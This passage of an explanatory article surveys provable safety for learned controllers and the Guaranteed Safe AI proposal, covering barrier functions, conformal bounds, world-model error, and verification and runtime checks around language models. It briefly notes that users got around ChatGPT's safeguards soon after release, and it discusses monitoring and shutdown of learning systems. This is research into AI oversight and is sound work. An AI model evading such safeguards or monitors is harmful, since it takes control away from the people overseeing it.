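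It builds on barrier functions. For a system with random disturbances, a barrier function B assigns each state a nonnegative number. B must be at least 1 at every unsafe state and at most η, a small number, at every starting state, and on average it must not increase from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most η. The same reasoning shows that a gambler who starts with 10 cents, can't borrow, and plays games with no advantage has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching a dollar.

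Checking the last condition requires a model of what happens next. Wang and colleagues train a neural network on recorded runs to predict the next state and its randomness. They train B and the controller inside this learned model, and repeat the process as the controller changes. The training pushes the barrier conditions to hold on average over sampled states but doesn't check them at every state, which is one reason the barrier is "soft".

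They tested the method on four simulated systems, including a rocket landing and a drone, each with 13 state variables. The two comparison methods, PPO-L and FOCOPS, limit the expected penalty for safety violations, so safe behaviour at other times can offset a visit to an unsafe state.

| | Two-variable system | Cart and pole | Rocket | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe runs, soft barriers | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
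| Safe runs, PPO-L | 98.9% | 89.3% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Safe runs, FOCOPS | 98.7% | 84.2% | 100% | 91% |
| Estimated lower bound, soft barriers | 97.6% | 86.6% | 89.9% | 93.2% |

The safe rates in the first three rows are measurements from 500 simulations per example, averaged over five training runs, and aren't certified. By the 3/n rule, even 500 safe runs in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about 0.6%.

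The last row is closer to a guarantee, but it also depends on samples. Wang and colleagues ran the learned model alongside the real environment (here, a simulator) and recorded the largest distance between them. They then enlarged the unsafe region by that distance, trained a new barrier, and subtracted its largest value on the sampled runs from 1 to get the bound. A larger distance could occur in a run they didn't sample. Even if the bound holds, it allows about 13 failures in 100 attempts for the cart and pole.

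They prove a theorem about the learned model. It applies to the real environment only in the limit of infinite data, and only if the data cover the whole state space and the barrier truly satisfies its conditions. They state that the method gives no deterministic safety guarantee. They also report that the trained barrier sometimes increases along a run, which they attribute to model error and cases the training missed.

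The method can't handle sudden jumps in the dynamics, such as a robot's foot hitting the ground. Training took about eight hours for the cart and pole and a day each for the rocket and the drone. The rocket and the drone also started from very small regions, with positions within 0.1 units of a point and no initial velocity. So handling 13 state variables doesn't show that the method scales better than POLAR-Express, which gave a deterministic proof for a system with 12.

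The group has continued to work on imperfect information. The NU IDEAS Lab's news page lists a 2024 paper on safe reinforcement learning from pixels and a 2025 paper on reinforcement learning with delays.

### Measuring the model's error

In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026), Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, who are outside Zhu's group, also learn a model of the environment, but they get a probabilistic guarantee from a finite amount of data. They note that many methods for provably safe control rely on control barrier functions, which are difficult to construct or verify at scale.

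Their main tool is conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to bound its next one. If the learned model makes 99 predictions on data it wasn't trained on, there is at least a 95% chance that its next error will be no larger than the 95th smallest of those 99 errors.

A safety proof needs the error bounds to hold for a whole run. For them to hold at all of 50 steps with 95% probability, the simplest method is to require 99.9% at each step, which makes the bounds very wide. Ma and colleagues instead calibrate on the largest weighted error in each complete run. They add the resulting error bounds to the learned model's predictions and do a reachability analysis, much as in the deterministic proofs. A further statistical bound covers the starting states, whose distribution is also unknown. In seven control tasks, including lane following and drone flight, their controllers had stronger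 provable guarantees than those from the comparison methods and still earned high rewards.

They make no assumptions about the form of the dynamics, so sudden jumps are allowed. But the statistical guarantee requires calibration data from the same conditions as the later operation. If engineers calibrate a drone's model in calm air and then fly it in gusts, the 95% guarantee no longer applies.

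## What these limits mean for assuring AI systems by proof

Some AI safety researchers want to prove, before a general AI system acts, that it will stay safe, as Zhu and his colleagues do for cars and drones. Zhu doesn't appear to have taken a public position on this. The IDEAS Lab says it researches cyber-physical and embodied systems, so any lesson for general AI is an inference from the group's technical results.

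### The proposal

The best-known version of the idea is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It proposes that safety-critical AI systems come with a quantitative guarantee that has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a sound bound on the probability that it doesn't.

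The cruise-control proof already has this structure. Its world model is the equations for the two cars, its specification is the minimum gap, and its verifier is POLAR-Express. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety they would give. POLAR-Express would probably reach level 9 of 10 for verifiers, the level that includes formal proof. The minimum gap is a hand-written rule about one limited property, so it would be around level 3 of 7 for specifications. A level 7 specification would encode everything humans might want in every context.

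Dalrymple and colleagues argue mainly that testing can't support high confidence. OpenAI had people evaluate ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. A proof also has to state its assumptions, which lets a regulator challenge them.

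### Objections and replies

The bridge example is weaker than it looks, because structural engineers estimate failure rates rather than prove that a bridge will stand. Andrew Dickson's central complaint in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is similar. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a proof about how an engineered system will behave in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the code was free of certain internal faults. One analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 80% of the risk of a Mars mission to other causes.

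Dickson expects guarantees to cover, at best, "rough approximations of such behavior, over short periods of time". A proof about six seconds of a modeled quadrotor's flight fits that description.

Dickson thinks even rough models of the threats that worry people most are out of reach. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people might require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. A reader objected that Dalrymple and colleagues propose easier things, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain known pathogens. They do, but they also suggest an AI that would verify the risk from any given sequence, and another that would design provably safe interventions in the climate. Dickson's objection seems right about those two AI proposals.

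Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, replied that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. This is also a good answer to some of the impossibility results. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a limit that applies to every sound verification system, however much computing power it has. Like the undecidability of reachability, this limit still allows proofs about particular systems. Distillation work by Zhu's group supports Omohundro's reply, since replacing a controller with a smoother one made a proof possible.

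Another commenter asked Omohundro the harder question of how anyone would specify that software never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. A programmer can prove that software never runs two motors in opposite directions, but this specification would need to cover every way in which the rest of the world could break. Omohundro then described a narrower aim that seems much more achievable, which is to build software and hardware that an AI attacker provably can't break into. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also favours using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

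### Cheaper proofs

AI may help a great deal with loose bounds and long computations, which are problems with the verifier. In 2024 Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. Many AI provers were already training on Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Omohundro expected AI systems to soon produce designs with verified safety properties quickly and cheaply.

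The same skill could be useful for controllers. Many safety proofs depend on finding an invariant set, a barrier function or a permitted range of control inputs. An AI could propose candidates, and a small, trusted program could check them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends this division of labour, under the name "certificate-producing AI". This approach would also protect against errors like CORA's on the quadrotor.

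A theorem in Mathlib is about mathematical objects, and mathematicians have defined every term in it. A Lean proof about a drone would start from equations that somebody chose, and Lean can't check whether those equations describe the drone accurately. Dickson expected AI to help more with proving than with modeling and specification, and so far that looks right.

### When the world model is wrong

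Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model should include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a safety proof covering n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the 50 steps of the cruise-control problem, this bound is 95% if ε is 0.1%, but only 61% if ε is 1%. For a task with 500 steps, like the pole-balancing benchmark, the bound is 61% even if ε is 0.1%.

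The proof can't supply ε, though. Engineers have to estimate it from data, and the estimate may fail when conditions change.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring safety under all of them, without assigning probabilities. This avoids false precision, but it has the same drawback as a larger disturbance bound in Zhu's work. Allowing for more pedestrian behaviours enlarges the reachable set, and eventually only a car that hardly moves can be proved safe.

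They also argue that if an AI can predict the world well enough to carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then accurate world models are possible and a verifier could have one too. This doesn't quite follow, because an AI with a plan only has to predict whether that plan will work, while a verifier has to cover everything that could go wrong. The AI's predictions may also come from a network that nobody can analyse. Their stronger reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them visible.

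Recent work hasn't settled the matter. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its priorities but says they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse, and cites methods for measuring the error between the two. Better predictions won't be enough by themselves, because errors in memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions (Yu, *Towards Safe World Models*, 2026).

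*Epistemic Traps* (2026) raises a different problem. A proof covers a fixed pair of policy and world model, but a system that keeps learning may settle into bad behaviour later. Dalrymple and colleagues partly anticipated this by suggesting that a system could run for a limited period, then shut down or enter a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Zhu's group would also have to verify a controller again after retraining it, because retraining invalidates the proof.

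### What counts as unsafe

The cruise-control car has a definite set of unsafe states, but a chatbot that must never give harmful advice does not. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about what harm is. Dalrymple and colleagues consider forbidding advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. A measurable stand-in for harm might work in ordinary cases but fail once a capable system optimizes against it.

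Household robots fall somewhere in between. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a project from Zhu's group, expresses safety rules for them in temporal logic, which can state conditions such as "always" and "eventually". One rule is that if the stove is on, it must eventually be turned off, which permits leaving it on all night. A rule with a deadline would be better, but Zhan and colleagues say current household simulators don't track time accurately enough to check one.

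They also asked language models to translate safety rules into logic. GPT-5.5's formulas had the correct meaning 71.4% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7's did 76.4% of the time. When the models planned actions in a simulated home, only 51.7% of GPT-5.5's runs and 41.2% of Claude's were both successful and safe.

Checking the runs against formal rules was still very useful. A language model acting as judge missed nearly 83% of the unsafe runs, and feedback from the formal checker improved safety about twice as much as the judge's feedback. But the checker examines only sampled runs, and Zhan and colleagues state that it gives no formal guarantee. They consider checking every possible state infeasible in many such settings, partly because there are too many states and partly because nobody has a usable probability model of a foundation model's outputs.

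### A safety check around a language model

Zhu's group has also tried letting a language model make driving decisions subject to a safety check. In *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to choose lanes for a simulated car on a three-lane highway, based on a program's written description of the traffic. An optimizer then looks for steering and acceleration commands that keep the car in the chosen lane and away from the predicted positions of other cars. If it finds none, the program reports this to GPT-4 and prompts it to choose again. If no choice works, the car stays in its current lane and brakes.

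As in the Simplex architecture, nobody has to verify the large network. The car had no collisions in five runs of 300 control steps each, while a competing language-model driver crashed in four of its five runs. In a second study, on lane changes, the group's system had no collisions in 17 runs, while the competitor's collision rate was 47.1%. Without the emergency braking, the group's own rate was 23.1%, so the car's safety clearly did not come from GPT-4's judgement. Seventeen runs is also a small sample, and having no collisions in it is compatible with a true collision rate of about 16%.

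A plan that passes the check is guaranteed to avoid collisions over the planning period, provided the car moves as its equations predict and the other cars stay within their predicted ranges. Wang and colleagues assume both conditions hold. Nothing ensures that an acceptable plan will exist at the next step, and the emergency braking does not account for the car behind.

The safety condition itself also seems to have a gap. As printed, it requires the car to stay at least a distance L from each end of the range where another car might be. If that range is longer than 2L, a position in the middle satisfies the condition, even though the other car could be exactly there. The ranges in the simulations may have been too short for this to matter. But verification wouldn't reveal such a mistake, because it would prove the condition as written.

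### Evidence from the road

Waymo's own studies report that its driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. This evidence comes from real roads and covers the whole car, including the perception networks that closed-loop proofs leave out. Unlike a proof, it doesn't require anyone to write down a world model.

But these statistics are averages over the conditions in which the cars drove. A good average can hide poor performance in a rare situation, such as a road closed for construction, and injury statistics omit mistakes that injure nobody. A proof would help with a road closure only if somebody had included it in the model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a self-driving car to monitor whether the assumptions in its world model still hold, and to switch to a backup system with weaker assumptions when they don't.

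Ruling out rare failures also takes a lot of driving. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a million safe miles would show a failure rate that is "probably" below one in a million. That is generous, since a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. By the 3/n rule, 95% confidence requires about three million safe miles. Dalrymple and colleagues add that inferring the failure rate from past miles can also go wrong if, for example, human drivers become more aggressive around driverless cars.

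### Proving the parts that can be specified

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, an October 2026 agenda by Xi Zheng, Ivan Ruchkin and 12 others, combines these kinds of evidence. It treats verification of unrestricted general-purpose models as a "grand challenge" that shouldn't be a prerequisite for deploying systems whose safety can be established in other ways. Engineers would instead divide a system into components with explicit contracts, each stating the component's assumptions and guarantees. They would prove what they can about the contracts, test what they can't prove, and use runtime assurance for what neither covers. After updating one component, they might have to recheck only the contracts the update affects.

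Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception is the weak point. If the perception network misses a pedestrian, every later component can work correctly but on the false premise that no pedestrian is there. They want perception components to pass on their uncertainty and to report "unknown" when necessary, but this helps only when the network has some indication that it might be wrong.

The plan also suits cars better than chatbots. A car can usually fall back on braking, which engineers can analyse. A chatbot can refuse to answer, but nobody has the definition of harm that the monitor needs to determine when the chatbot should refuse.
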